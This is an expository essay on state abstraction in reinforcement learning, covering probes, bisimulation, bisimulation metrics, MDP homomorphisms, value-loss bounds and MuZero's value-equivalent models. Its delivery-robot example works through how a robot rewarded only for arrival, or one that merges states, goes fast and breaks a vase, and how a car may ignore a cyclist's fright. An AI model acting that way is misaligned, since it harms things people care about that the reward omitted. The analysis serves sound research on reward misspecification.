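# Which task-relevant abstractions a bounded learner keeps, and whether they match human concepts

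## What an agent can keep, and what counts as a human concept

A state abstraction is a rule by which an agent treats different situations as the same. The idea is used in reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies agents that learn by acting and receiving rewards. A human or artificial driver in a busy city meets far more detail than it can store or think about. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025) uses this example to separate relevant details, such as traffic lights, other cars and the movements of pedestrians, from irrelevant ones, such as the colour of the buildings and the species of the roadside trees. An agent that ignores the irrelevant details has fewer situations to learn about and can more easily apply what it learns in one city to another.

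An agent still has to ignore parts of the world when it runs on a bigger computer. In 2024 Javed and Sutton proposed the big world hypothesis, which *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) restates as the claim that in many decision problems the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than its environment, and can neither perceive the whole state of the world nor represent the best action for every state. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger!*, prove the hypothesis for one class of worlds. Their agent is a small machine running inside its environment, as a pattern of cells might run inside Conway's Game of Life, a grid of black and white cells that can carry out any computation. Such an agent always has less capacity than the world around it, however large it grows. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) make a similar argument in *Embedded Agency*. A complete model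 of the world would have to include a complete model of the agent, which alone would be as big as the agent.

These arguments rule out a perfect model but don't establish which details to drop. Working that out requires a description of the agent's problem precise enough to calculate with.

### States, values and partitions

The standard description is the *Markov decision process* (MDP), which consists of a set of states (the possible configurations of the world), a set of actions, the probability of reaching each next state after each action, a reward for each step, and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current state and action. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, 2020) illustrates the definition with a textbook maze, a grid four cells wide and three high with a wall in one cell. The eleven open cells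 are the states, and the actions are up, down, left and right. Entering the top right corner gives a reward of 1, entering the cell below it gives a reward of -1, and either event ends the episode. All other moves give a reward of 0.

A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. "Go up if you can, otherwise go right" is a policy for the maze. It works from every cell except the bottom right corner, where it leads straight into the penalty.

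A reward that arrives k steps later counts γᵏ times as much, where γ is the *discount factor*. Abel sets γ to 0.99. The agent needs five moves from the bottom left corner to collect its reward of 1, so that reward is worth 0.99⁴, or about 0.96, at the start.

That figure is the *value* of the starting cell under the policy. In general the value of a state is the expected sum of discounted rewards from there on:

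V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

The *Q-value* is the same quantity after a given first action, Q(s, a) = E[r + γV(s′)], where s′ is the next state. In the cell immediately left of the penalty, going right has a Q-value of −1, while going up has a Q-value of 0.99 if the agent acts well afterwards, because the next move collects the reward.

A *state abstraction* is a function φ that maps each state to one abstract state. It therefore divides the states into non-overlapping groups, called a partition. Abel's example is a wide hallway with an exit at the far end. An agent whose only goal is to reach the exit does not need to know its sideways position, so it can treat all cells at the same distance along the hall as one abstract state. For a hallway 5 cells wide and 20 long, this reduces the number of states from 100 to 20.

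Merging states can make an agent perform worse because it has to follow the same rule in every state in a group. The environment produces a state, φ replaces it with the name of its group, and the agent chooses an action knowing only that name. In the hallway this does no harm. In the maze, suppose the agent merges the cell to the left of the reward with the cell directly below that one. Going right collects the reward from the upper cell but the penalty from the lower one, and going up from the upper cell runs into the edge of the grid, so no single action works well in both. Abel measures this harm as *value loss*, which is the value of the best possible policy minus the value of the best policy that the agent can express in terms of its groups.

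### Needed, readable and used

A trained neural network seldom contains an explicit list of groups of inputs. It turns each input into successive layers of numbers, called activations, and researchers have to infer from those numbers, or from the network's behavior, which inputs it treats alike. The claim that "the agent keeps the distinction" can therefore mean three different things, which are easy to confuse.

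A distinction between two situations is *needed* if a theory of abstraction forbids merging them because the agent could lose reward. (The condition for merging varies by theory. Bisimulation requires matching rewards and transitions, while value equivalence requires only matching value updates.) The distinction is *readable* if someone with access to the agent's activations could tell the two situations apart, and *used* if the agent's behaviour depends on it. For example, sideways position in the hallway is not needed. A network that receives camera images of the hallway may well encode that position in its activations because the images show it, but this doesn't establish whether the network steers by it.

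Researchers test readability with a *probe*, a simple classifier or regression trained on a network's activations. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the procedure. The researcher runs a trained network on labeled inputs and records the activations h at some layer, then fits the probe, a much smaller model, to predict the label from h and scores its predictions. The probe is usually linear, ŷ = g(Wh + b), where W and b are fitted numbers and g turns the result into a prediction. In the hallway, the label could be "left half" or "right half".

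A probe may score high because it learned the task itself, so Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019 that researchers also train it on random labels and subtract that score from the real one. They called the difference selectivity. A probe that scores 90% on real labels and 85% on random ones reveals little about the network. Belinkov reports that linear probes tend to have high selectivity and more flexible ones low selectivity. A high score may also reflect a different concept from the one being tested. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) describes a probe for grammatical category that may instead be detecting which word is present, since the word usually determines the category. Low scores are also hard to interpret, because the network may hold the information in a form that a simple probe cannot extract.

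Even a perfect, valid probe score doesn't show whether the network uses the information the probe reads. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a small example. A model chooses between answers 0 and 1 by scoring each and picking the higher score. Answer 0 always scores 0. Answer 1 scores −2 when the correct answer is 0 and −1 when it is 1, so the model always picks answer 0. Yet anyone who sees answer 1's score can tell without error which answer is correct.

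Something similar happens in real networks. Belinkov describes an experiment in which Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained language models on data where a linguistic property had the same value in every example, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to read the property.

To find out about use, one has to interfere with the network. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe two ways of doing so. One removes the information. The probe has found a direction w in the space of activations, and the researcher subtracts whatever part of h lies along it,

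h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w,

then lets the network run on from h̃. If performance falls, the network was relying on something along that direction. The other method, activation patching, copies the relevant part of the activations from an input that has the property into a run on an input that lacks it. A shift of the output towards the property is evidence of use.

Results from such interventions are mixed. In 2021, Elazar and colleagues removed parts of speech and syntactic relations from a language model and found that removing a property with a high probe score did not necessarily cause a large drop in performance. Earlier, in 2018, Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe to adjust a model's activations for subject-verb agreement, and the model got better on sentences that test agreement. So networks use some of what probes can read, but we can't tell which part from the probe score. Interventions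 can also mislead. Removing one concept can damage neighbouring ones, and an unchanged output may mean only that the network holds a second copy elsewhere. Barez and colleagues conclude that probes are best for generating hypotheses, which causal tests should then check.

A cruder test is to move the agent sideways in the hallway, hold everything else fixed, and see whether it acts differently. This test needs no access to activations, so it can also be used on people.

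### Three measures of a human concept

Probing requires labels chosen in advance. Belinkov notes that this limits the work to existing annotated datasets, often in English, and to properties that researchers already suspected were relevant. Probing also treats a human concept as a label that people will attach to an example.

Raman, Milani and Fang (2026), in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, adopt the simplest version of that view. Each concept is a yes-or-no question about the state, such as whether the paddle in a video game is to one side of a line. A list of k such questions sorts the states into at most 2ᵏ groups, so the list defines a state abstraction with human-readable parts. They call a concept decision-relevant if an agent without it would confuse states that require different actions.

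The smallest example has four positions in a ring, numbered 1 to 4. Positions 1 and 3 give a reward of 1 per step, positions 2 and 4 give nothing, and the agent may stay or move to a neighbour. An agent that observes only whether its number is even has enough information to stay on odd numbers and move off even ones, which earns it 9.5 in discounted reward. An agent that observes only whether its number is divisible by three earns 9.1, because it cannot distinguish position 1 from positions 2 and 4 and so leaves position 1 when it should stay. People can label "even" and "divisible by three" equally well, but only "even" suits the task.

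Raman and colleagues also carry over a guarantee from the theory of abstraction. If states that share all their answers never differ by more than ε in the Q-value of any action, the value loss is at most 2ε/(1 − γ)². This bound is loose. When γ is 0.99 and rewards are at most 1, no value can exceed 100, but an ε of 0.01 already allows a loss of 200.

*Similarity judgements* are another way to measure a concept. Researchers ask people how alike two things are, or which of three is the odd one out, and build a map in which things people find similar lie close together. The method needs no vocabulary, so it can detect distinctions that nobody has named, and it allows for differences of degree. But people's answers depend on what they think the comparison is for.

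The remaining measure is based on people's decisions. For example, a researcher changes one feature of a scene and checks whether the driver brakes. A distinction that affects people's decisions is the human counterpart of one that a network uses, and it is tied just as closely to the task.

Whether someone has a concept can depend on how it is measured. A driver can name the lime trees on a street when asked, and may judge two avenues alike because both have trees, but she brakes at the same moment with or without them. Tree species is a concept for her if we measure by labels, perhaps if we measure by similarity judgments, but not if we measure by decisions. A finding that a network "has human concepts" therefore means little unless we know which measure was used.

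Some overlap between human and machine concepts is plausible. *Concepts in Bounded Rationality* (Abel, 2019) imagines an agent with little memory planning its way to work through a city. If it plans in single motor movements, the tree of possible futures quickly fills its memory. If it plans in buildings, doors and bus rides, it can find a good route. Good concepts, in this account, balance simplicity, which makes planning easier, against the power to represent good decisions. People face limits too, so people and artificial agents with the same task might settle on similar concepts. But the argument depends on a shared task and comparable limits, and people acquire their concepts for many tasks.

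### What people care about

All three measures concern the distinctions people draw, which may not be the ones they care about. The driver has a word for lime trees but may be indifferent to them. People can also care about a distinction they have no word for. Suppose a self-driving car overtakes a cyclist so closely that she is badly frightened, though unhurt. She minds a great deal, but has no particular word for the gap at which an overtaking car becomes frightening. If the car's reward counts only journey time and collisions, the car can group a close pass with a wide one without losing any reward, provided both took equally long and neither caused a collision.

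Demski and Garrabrant suggest why this could be a general difficulty. They write that everything people value seems to exist only in high-level models of the world, which contain tables and chairs rather than atoms. They see an advantage in this, since people can keep their values when their theory of physics changes. But it also means that what people value depends on one way of grouping the world, and an agent that groups it differently may have no state that corresponds to what people value.

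One reply is that the designer should have put the cyclist's fright into the reward. Sutton's *reward hypothesis*, which Abel adopts as a working assumption, holds that any goal can be understood as maximising the expected sum of some reward signal. If that is right, an abstraction that preserves value under a complete reward would preserve what people care about. In practice, however, designers have to write the reward down without a complete list of what they care about.

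Two questions about actual learners remain. The first is whether the theories of abstraction predict what a learner represents. They specify what an agent can ignore without losing reward, but a trained network may not ignore it. The second is whether a learner that compresses its world to preserve value discards what matters to people. This could happen even if the learner followed the theory exactly, because the theory counts only losses of the reward that the designer supplied.

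## A delivery robot and a vase: bisimulation and coarser ways of merging states

A robot has to carry a parcel from room L to room R, past a vase. The state has three parts: the robot's location (L or R), the condition of the vase (intact or broken), and a screen on the wall (lit or dark). The screen flickers at random and affects nothing else. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 states.

In L the robot can choose between two actions. "Fast" always reaches R, but breaks the vase on the way if it is still intact. "Slow" leaves the vase as it is, but reaches R only half the time and otherwise stays in L. The robot receives a reward of 1 when it reaches R. R is final, so the robot stays there whatever it does, though time keeps running. The discount factor is 0.9.

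Going fast is worth 1, because the reward arrives at once. The value V of always going slowly satisfies

V = ½ · 1 + ½ · 0.9 · V,

which gives V = 0.5/0.55, or about 0.909. If the designer rewards nothing but arrival, the best policy is therefore to go fast every time and break the vase.

The designer could also make the reward depend on the vase. Two natural ways to do this are to subtract c once, when the robot breaks the vase, or to subtract c at every step that begins with the vase broken, including those after the robot has arrived. A person looking at the scene can name the state of the vase as easily as the state of the screen, but would probably care only about the vase. Which of these states the robot has to track depends on the reward and on which theory of abstraction one applies.

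### Bisimulation

The most cautious of the standard theories is bisimulation, which computer scientists first used to compare concurrent programs. Two states s and t are bisimilar if, for every action a and every class C of bisimilar states,

R(s, a) = R(t, a) and Σ P(s, a, s′) = Σ P(t, a, s′),

where R is the expected immediate reward, P(s, a, s′) is the probability of moving from s to s′ under action a, and both sums run over the states s′ in C. The two states need not lead to the same places. They only need the same chance of leading into each class. The definition looks circular, since it uses the classes it is meant to define, but among all the partitions that satisfy it there is a single coarsest one, and that is the one people mean.

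With a reward for arrival only, the robot's eight states fall into two classes, "in L" and "in R". From any state in L, going fast gives a reward of 1 and reaches R with probability 1, while going slowly gives an expected reward of ½ and reaches R with probability ½. These values don't depend on the vase or the screen, so the abstraction omits both. The definition of bisimulation doesn't take into account that the robot controls the vase but not the screen, or that a broken vase stays broken, though a person might object that these facts matter.

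If breaking the vase carries a penalty of c, there are three classes. Going fast from L now gives a reward of 1 − c if the vase is intact and 1 if it is broken, so those two states can't be merged. In R the robot can no longer break the vase, so its condition again makes no difference. The three classes are "parcel undelivered, vase at risk", "parcel undelivered, no vase at risk" and "delivered". None of them matches "vase intact", which is true throughout the first class and in half of the third.

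If the robot receives a penalty of c at every step while the vase is broken, there are four classes. The vase matters even after delivery, because a robot in R receives the penalty forever if the vase is broken and no penalty if it is intact. Only this reward produces classes that match the two labels a person would have used, location and vase.

### Finding the classes by splitting

Dean and Givan (1997), in *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, gave an algorithm for computing the partition, and Givan, Dean and Greig restated the framework in terms of bisimulation in 2003. It starts with groups that are too large and splits them:

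1. Put two states in the same block if they have the same immediate reward for every action.
2. Look for a block C, a block B and an action such that some states in C have a different probability of landing in B than others. Dean and Givan call such a block unstable.
3. Split C into the largest pieces within which that probability is constant, and go back to step 2. Stop when every block is stable.

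For the three rewards above, the algorithm finishes at step 1, because the immediate rewards already separate all the states that need separating. Further splitting is necessary when states differ only in what happens later. Suppose the robot is penalized for a broken vase only while it stands in R, where the owner is waiting. All four states in L then have the same immediate rewards and start in one block, while the states in R divide into an intact block and a broken one. Going slowly from L reaches the intact block with probability ½ if the vase is intact and 0 if it is broken. The block for L is therefore unstable, and the algorithm splits it. The vase becomes relevant in L because of the later penalty in R.

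Dean and Givan prove that the procedure always ends in the same place, the coarsest stable refinement of the first partition, and that an exact solution of the smaller problem gives an exact solution of the original. The number of splits grows in proportion to the number of blocks in the final partition, and the number of stability checks grows with its square. That is cheap if the final partition is small and someone can describe the blocks cheaply. The second condition often fails. A world described by n yes-or-no variables has 2ⁿ states, so a program has to describe each block by a logical formula instead of listing its members, and Dean and Givan show that finding the coarsest partition with the formulas in their simplest form is NP-hard. (For NP-hard problems no efficient general method is known.)

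One way round this is to split the states more than necessary, since a plan made with the finer partition is still optimal. Dean and Givan show that an earlier method by Boutilier and Dearden, which keeps or drops whole variables, splits too much in this way. The method would drop the screen and keep location and vase for the robot that is penalized once for breaking the vase, giving four classes where three would do. The extra class is the downside of an abstraction that a person can read as a list of features. The concept lists of Raman and colleagues have the same limitation, since a yes-or-no question about the vase separates its two states in both rooms.

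### A distance between states

Bisimulation ignores how much a difference matters. A penalty of one millionth for breaking the vase produces the same three classes as a penalty of 1. In a world with noisy measurements, hardly any two states would have exactly equal rewards and probabilities, so bisimulation would merge almost nothing.

In 2004 Ferns, Panangaden and Precup replaced the yes-or-no relation with a distance, the bisimulation metric. Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes*, write it as

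d(s, t) = maxₐ { |R(s, a) − R(t, a)| + γ W(P(·|s, a), P(·|t, a); d) }.

The first term is the difference in immediate reward, and the second compares the distributions over next states that the action leads to. W is the Wasserstein distance, the least total movement needed to turn one probability distribution into the other, where moving a unit of probability from s′ to t′ counts as d(s′, t′). Taking the maximum selects the action under which the two states differ most.

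Like the definition of bisimulation, the formula refers to itself, so we start with all distances at zero, compute the right-hand side, put the results back in, and repeat. Tao and colleagues show that after n rounds the error is at most γⁿR̄/(1 − γ), where R̄ is the largest difference in immediate reward between any two states. For the robot, R̄ is 1, so 66 rounds are enough to bring the error below 0.01.

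The robot with a one-time penalty of c for breaking the vase has two states in L, one with the vase intact and one with it broken, and d is the distance between them. Going fast gives rewards that differ by c and leads from both states to R, where the vase no longer matters, so this action contributes c. Going slowly gives equal rewards. Half the probability arrives in R from either state and needs no moving. The other half stays in L and has to be moved between the two states, so this action contributes 0.9 × ½ × d. The distance d is the larger of c and 0.45d, so it equals c, and a penalty of one millionth puts the two states one millionth apart.

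When a broken vase lowers the reward by c at every step, the distance between intact and broken states in R is greater, because the difference in reward continues forever. With c = 0.05, successive rounds give 0.05, 0.095, 0.1355 and so on, approaching 0.5, which is ten times the difference in reward on a single step.

States that differ only in the screen have distance zero under all these rewards. In *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025) prove the same for any distraction that evolves independently of the task and never affects the reward. This property has led researchers to train neural networks to imitate the metric, and Echchahed and Castro's survey lists metric-based training as one of six families of methods. If the robot is rewarded only for arrival, states that differ only in whether the vase is broken also have distance zero, although the vase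 isn't a distraction in this sense because the robot's actions change it.

The metric is useful because it limits how much two states can differ in value: |V*(s) − V*(t)| ≤ d(s, t), where V* is the value under the best policy. When the penalty for breaking the vase is 0.05, the two values in L are 0.95 and 1, so their difference equals the distance. When the penalty is 0.2, the robot does better to go slowly past an intact vase. The values are then 0.909 and 1, and the distance of 0.2 is more than twice their difference.

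A distance between states does not determine which ones to merge. Suppose the penalties for breaking three vases are 0, 0.05 and 0.10, and the designer wants to merge states less than 0.06 apart. The middle vase could join either neighbour, but the outer two are too far apart to share a group, so the result depends on which pair is merged first. This makes approximate merging harder than exact merging. Even-Dar and Mansour (2003), in *Approximate Equivalence of Markov Decision Processes*, prove that finding the smallest model equivalent to a given one within a tolerance ε is NP-hard, even when the states are listed explicitly. Deciding whether two models are exactly equivalent takes only polynomial time.

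### Mirror images

Both bisimulation and its metric compare what the *same* action does in two states, so they don't capture a kind of similarity that people notice easily. Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026), in *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, illustrate this with a two-by-two grid. The agent starts in the bottom left corner, the goal is in the top right, and the actions are up, down, left and right. The other two corners are both one step from the goal, but that step is right from the top left corner and up from the bottom right. Because "right" reaches the goal from the top left but runs into the wall from the bottom right, the two corners are not bisimilar, and bisimulation merges none of the grid's four states.

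Folding the grid along the diagonal from start to goal would lay one corner on the other, provided that "up" and "right" also changed places, and "down" and "left" too. Ravindran and Barto (2001), in *Symmetries and Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, extended Dean and Givan's framework to allow for this, after pointing out that the original treats such symmetric grids as impossible to reduce. Their tool is the *MDP homomorphism*. It consists of a function f that maps each state to an abstract state and, for each state s, a function gₛ that maps the actions available there to abstract actions. The two have to satisfy

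R′(f(s), gₛ(a)) = R(s, a)

P′(f(s), gₛ(a), f(s′)) = Σ P(s, a, s″),

where R′ and P′ belong to the smaller model and the sum runs over all states s″ that f sends to the same place as s′. If gₛ leaves every action as it is, these are the conditions for bisimulation again. What is new is that the relabelling may differ from state to state.

In the small grid, f merges the two middle corners and leaves three abstract states. A table of Q-values for the original grid has 16 entries, one for each state-action pair, and the fold groups them in pairs, leaving 8. Halvagal and colleagues describe the abstract actions in phrases such as "move towards goal", which is also how a person might explain the task. Ravindran and Barto prove that each state-action pair has the same optimal Q-value as its image in the smaller model, and that undoing the relabelling turns an optimal policy for the smaller model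 into one for the original.

Renaming "fast" and "slow" doesn't help with the vase, because it can't turn rewards of 1 − c and ½ into rewards of 1 and ½. But if a second starting room had the two buttons swapped on its control panel, a homomorphism would merge it with L, while bisimulation would keep the two rooms separate.

### Five ways to merge states

Bisimulation and homomorphisms preserve a whole model of the task, including the consequences of foolish actions. An agent that only wants to act well can get by with less. In 2006 Li, Walsh and Littman put the existing proposals in order, from the finest abstraction to the coarsest, with two states that merge at one level also merging at all later ones. Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, restate the five levels and their guarantees. The guarantees concern Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates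 Q-values from experience. With an abstraction φ in place, the robot takes action a in state s, receives reward r, arrives in s′, and moves its estimate of Q(φ(s), a) some way towards

r + γ maxₐ′ Q(φ(s′), a′).

The table also shows what each level does with the two vases in L when breaking one costs 0.05.

| Abstraction | What merged states must have in common | Merges the two vases at c = 0.05 | Q-learning with merged states |
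|---|---|---|---|
| Model-irrelevance (bisimulation) | Rewards and chances of reaching each merged class, for every action | No | Converges to an optimal policy |
| Qπ-irrelevance | Q-values of every action under every policy | No | Converges to an optimal policy |
| Q*-irrelevance | Q-values of every action under the best policy | No | Converges to an optimal policy |
| a*-irrelevance | The best action and its value | No | May fail to converge if the robot changes its behaviour as it learns, but its preferred actions are optimal |
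| Policy-irrelevance (π*) | The best action | Yes | Can converge to a policy that is not optimal |

In the second row, "every policy" must mean every policy that treats merged states alike. Otherwise even a robot whose reward doesn't depend on the vase would have to keep track of it. For example, a policy might go slowly past intact vases and fast past broken ones. Under that policy, a first slow attempt is worth 0.909 with an intact vase and 0.95 with a broken one, although the two states are bisimilar when only arrival counts.

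The vase column follows from four Q-values. With c at 0.05, going fast is worth 0.95 and going slowly 0.9275 if the vase is intact, and 1 and 0.95 if it is broken. Going fast is best in both states, so policy-irrelevance merges them. The four finer abstractions keep them apart because the best values differ (0.95 and 1). At this value of c, the robot needs to distinguish an intact vase from a broken one to predict its reward, but not to choose its action. When c is above 1/11, or about 0.091, going slowly is best if the vase is intact, and no level of the ordering merges the two states.

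Walsh and colleagues give a grid-world example in which coarser abstractions discard more features. The state consists of a position (X and Y), a colour and a counter. Besides moving, the agent can advance the counter, for a fixed penalty of 1, or advance the colour, for a penalty that grows with the colour's current value. Neither action is ever worth taking. Q*-irrelevance discards the counter but keeps the colour, because the penalty for advancing the colour depends on it. The next level, a*-irrelevance, also discards the colour, so the agent can still tell which action is best and what return to expect from it, but not how much worse a wrong action would be. Policy-irrelevance keeps only X, and planning with X alone produces a suboptimal policy.

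Merging states that have the same best action can lead an agent to choose a different one, as a variant of the delivery job shows. This variant has no vase and adds a room K in front of L. In either room the robot can carry on or hand the parcel to a courier. Carrying on takes it from K to L for no reward, or from L to R for a reward of 1. Using the courier ends the job, with a reward of 0.88 in K and 0.98 in L. Carrying on is better in both rooms, since it is worth 0.9 in K and 1 in L, so policy-irrelevance merges them. Merging loses the fact that K leads to L. If a planner gives the two rooms equal weight, carrying on in its model delivers the parcel half the time and otherwise leads back to the merged room. Carrying on until the parcel arrives is then worth 0.909, while the courier is worth 0.93, the average of 0.88 and 0.98. The planner therefore chooses the courier, which is the worse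 choice in both rooms.

This problem doesn't arise with the vase at c = 0.05. Going fast beats going slowly by at least 0.0225, whatever mixture of intact and broken vases the merged robot meets. Policy-irrelevance is safe in this case, but its definition alone doesn't guarantee that safety.

### How much a merged robot loses

Now suppose that breaking the vase carries a penalty of 0.2 and that the robot cannot see the vase. The best choice is to go slowly when the vase is intact, for a value of 0.909, and fast when it is broken, for a value of 1. Because the robot can't tell which case it is in, it has to do the same in both. If it goes fast, it gets 0.8 instead of 0.909 when the vase is intact, a loss of 0.109. If it goes slowly, it gets 0.909 instead of 1 when the vase is broken, a loss of 0.091. Going slowly has the higher average value if more than about 45% of the vases are intact.

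*Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2017) gives a guarantee for this kind of situation. The loss from merging states is at most 2ε/(1 − γ)², where ε is the largest difference in any action's Q-value between merged states. Raman and colleagues apply the same guarantee to human-readable concepts. The robot's Q-values are 0.8 and 1 for going fast, and 0.909 and 0.95 for going slowly, so ε is 0.2 and the bound is 0.4/0.01 = 40.

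The true loss is at most 0.109. Abel and colleagues point out that the bound is meaningless once it reaches the highest possible value, 1/(1 − γ). That value is 10 here, but the robot is rewarded for only one delivery, so its total reward can never exceed 1.

The proof shows where the excess comes from. In the first step, the merged model's estimate of a Q-value may be off by ε, and since that estimate depends on the model's estimates for later states, the errors can add up to ε(1 + γ + γ² + …) = ε/(1 − γ), which is 2 for the robot. In the second step, the agent may overrate a bad action by 2 and underrate the best one by 2, so it can lose 4 in a single choice. The third step assumes that the agent makes such a choice at every moment from then on, which multiplies the loss by another factor of 10.

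The delivery job is far from this worst case. The robot can make the mistake of going fast only once, because doing so ends the job. It can repeat the mistake of going slowly past a broken vase, which loses 0.05 per attempt, but half the attempts succeed. The discounted total loss is 0.05/0.55, or about 0.091, which is less than twice the loss from a single attempt. The bound doesn't reflect this because it depends on the task only through ε and γ.

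Using more facts gives a better bound. Ravindran and Barto, in *Approximate Homomorphisms*, measure errors in reward and errors in transition probability separately:

loss ≤ (2/(1 − γ)) · (Kᵣ + (γ/(1 − γ)) · δ · Kₚ/2),

where Kᵣ is the largest gap between a true reward and the merged model's reward, Kₚ is the corresponding gap in the chances of reaching each group, and δ is the range of rewards in the merged model. Merging the vases changes none of the chances of reaching R, so Kₚ is zero. If the model weights the two vases equally, it puts the reward for going fast at 0.9, and Kᵣ is 0.1. The bound comes to 2. That is a twentieth of the other figure, though it still exceeds anything the robot could earn. By contrast, Abel and colleagues' own bound for states with similar rewards and transitions also grows with the number of states, and for this eight-state world it allows a loss of 2,920.

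More recent work has not removed the problem. Tao and colleagues derive bounds for merged states that are strictly tighter than those from the standard bisimulation metric. But Raman and colleagues (2026) still use the bound of Abel and colleagues, and say a tighter one is hard to obtain because the factor 1/(1 − γ)² is standard in this kind of analysis.

Experiments also show losses well below the bound. Abel and colleagues solved five small problems exactly, merged states whose Q-values lay within ε, and measured how well the resulting policy did in the original problem. The discount factor was 0.95, so the bound becomes meaningless at ε = 0.025. In a ten-state chain, raising ε reduced the number of states without any loss. In a grid with randomly placed mines, the loss was very small. In Taxi, where the agent has to deliver passengers, the number of states fell between ε = 0.02 and ε =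 0.025 without any loss, but performance dropped sharply at higher ε. Abel and colleagues attribute the drop to the task having a goal, because the agent receives no reward once merging removes a fact it needs to reach that goal. In a problem with 100 states and random transitions, no two states had identical Q-values, so exact merging did not reduce their number. Approximate merging made the policy only a little worse with each increase in ε, because many other policies were almost as good as the best.

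In these cases, the loss depends on whether merging changes how the agent ranks its actions. Ravindran and Barto note that even an approximate model can yield an optimal policy, since acting well requires only the right ranking. At c = 0.05, the robot that cannot see the vase loses nothing because "fast" ranks first either way, yet Abel and colleagues' bound is already 10.

The bound is no better at predicting what will happen to the vase. Suppose again that the merged robot weights intact and broken vases equally. When the penalty for breaking a vase is 0.18, the robot values going fast at 0.91 and going slowly at 0.909, so it goes fast and breaks every intact vase. A robot that could tell intact vases from broken ones would spare them. When the penalty rises to 0.19, the merged robot goes slowly and breaks none, and the bound rises from 36 to 38.

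## MuZero: a model that only has to get values right

The calculations for the delivery robot started from a complete list of states and transition probabilities. A program that learns from a screen or a game board has no such list, so it has to learn a model before it can plan. MuZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learns a model that can leave out most of what is on the screen. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, trained it on three board games and 57 Atari video games without giving it the rules. A year later, in *MuZero* (2020), they explained that knowing an umbrella will keep you dry is more useful than modeling the pattern of raindrops in the air.

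### The parts and the loss

MuZero consists of three functions, which its designers train together as neural networks.

- The *encoder* h turns recent observations, such as screen images, into an array of numbers called the hidden state.
- The *dynamics function* g takes a hidden state and a possible action, and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state.
- The *prediction function* f has two outputs, or heads. The policy head gives a probability for each action, and the value head estimates the value of the hidden state.

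To choose a move, MuZero searches a tree of possible futures that starts from the encoded present. In each simulation it walks down the tree, and at every hidden state it takes the action with the largest

Q + c · p · √N / (1 + n).

Q is the average value the search has found so far after that action, p is the policy head's probability for the action, N is the number of times the search has tried any action there, and n is the number of times it has tried this one. The second term, weighted by c, steers the search towards actions with a high p and a low n. When the walk reaches a new hidden state, g and f supply the reward, value and action probabilities, but not the next board or screen, and the search updates the averages along its path. After 800 simulations in board games, or 50 in Atari, MuZero picks its action according to how often the search tried each one.

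Training compares the model's predictions with recorded games. The program encodes the observation at time t, then applies the dynamics function five times, using the actions it actually took. The loss is

Σₖ [ ℓʳ(uₜ₊ₖ, rₖ) + ℓᵛ(zₜ₊ₖ, vₖ) + ℓᵖ(πₜ₊ₖ, pₖ) ] + c′‖θ‖²,

where k counts the steps, each ℓ measures the gap between a target and a prediction, and the last term keeps the network's weights θ small. The reward target u is the reward that the program received. The value target z is the final result in a board game. In Atari, it is the discounted rewards of the next few steps plus the search's own value estimate after them. The policy target π is the share of visits that the search gave to each action, so the policy head learns to imitate the search.

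No term in MuZero's loss compares a predicted observation with a real one, or a hidden state with the true state of the game. The loss neither encourages nor penalises keeping details that don't help the network predict rewards, values or the search's choices.

MuZero matched its predecessor AlphaZero, which was given the rules, at Go, chess and shogi. It also beat the best earlier program in 42 of the 57 Atari games. At Go, it still matched AlphaZero when both searched for ten seconds per move, about a hundred times longer than in training. But in Atari the benefit of extra search levelled off at around 100 simulations, and Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest this may be because the model is less accurate there.

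### Value equivalence

A theory of such models came from Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. It is based on a calculation that planners carry out again and again. Given a policy π and a function v that assigns a number to every state, a planner computes

(T_π v)(s) = E[r + γv(s′)],

which is the expected reward from s plus the discounted v of the next state. This is the *Bellman update*. Repeating it with the same policy leads to that policy's true value function, whatever v the planner started from.

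Two models are *value equivalent* with respect to a set of policies Π and a set of functions 𝒱 if they give the same Bellman update for every policy in Π and every function in 𝒱. A model is acceptable if it is value equivalent to the real environment.

Suppose the delivery robot earns a reward only for arriving, and its model is correct except that it treats vases as unbreakable. If every function in 𝒱 depends only on the robot's location, the model gives the right updates and is acceptable. It stops being acceptable if 𝒱 also includes a function that is 1 when the vase is intact and 0 when it is broken. For going fast past an intact vase, the true update is then 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1, but the model gives 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9. The choice of policies matters too. If Π contains only "always go slowly", a model can be wrong about everything that happens when the robot goes fast and still be acceptable.

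Each new policy or function adds a condition that a model must meet, so enlarging either set can only rule models out. The true model meets every condition, and Grimm and colleagues prove that it is the only model that does when the sets include all policies and all functions.

They also calculate how quickly the others disappear. Take a world with 10 states and 4 actions in which the rewards are known. For each of the 40 state-action pairs, a model needs ten probabilities of reaching the next state. These add up to 1, so nine can vary, and the whole table has 360 free dimensions. With m independent policies and k independent functions, the acceptable tables form a set of dimension at most

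|S|(|S||A| − mk),

where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. Let m be 4, for example with one policy for each action that always takes it. The bound is then 10 × (40 − 4k), which leaves at most 200 free dimensions for k = 5 and none for k = 10.

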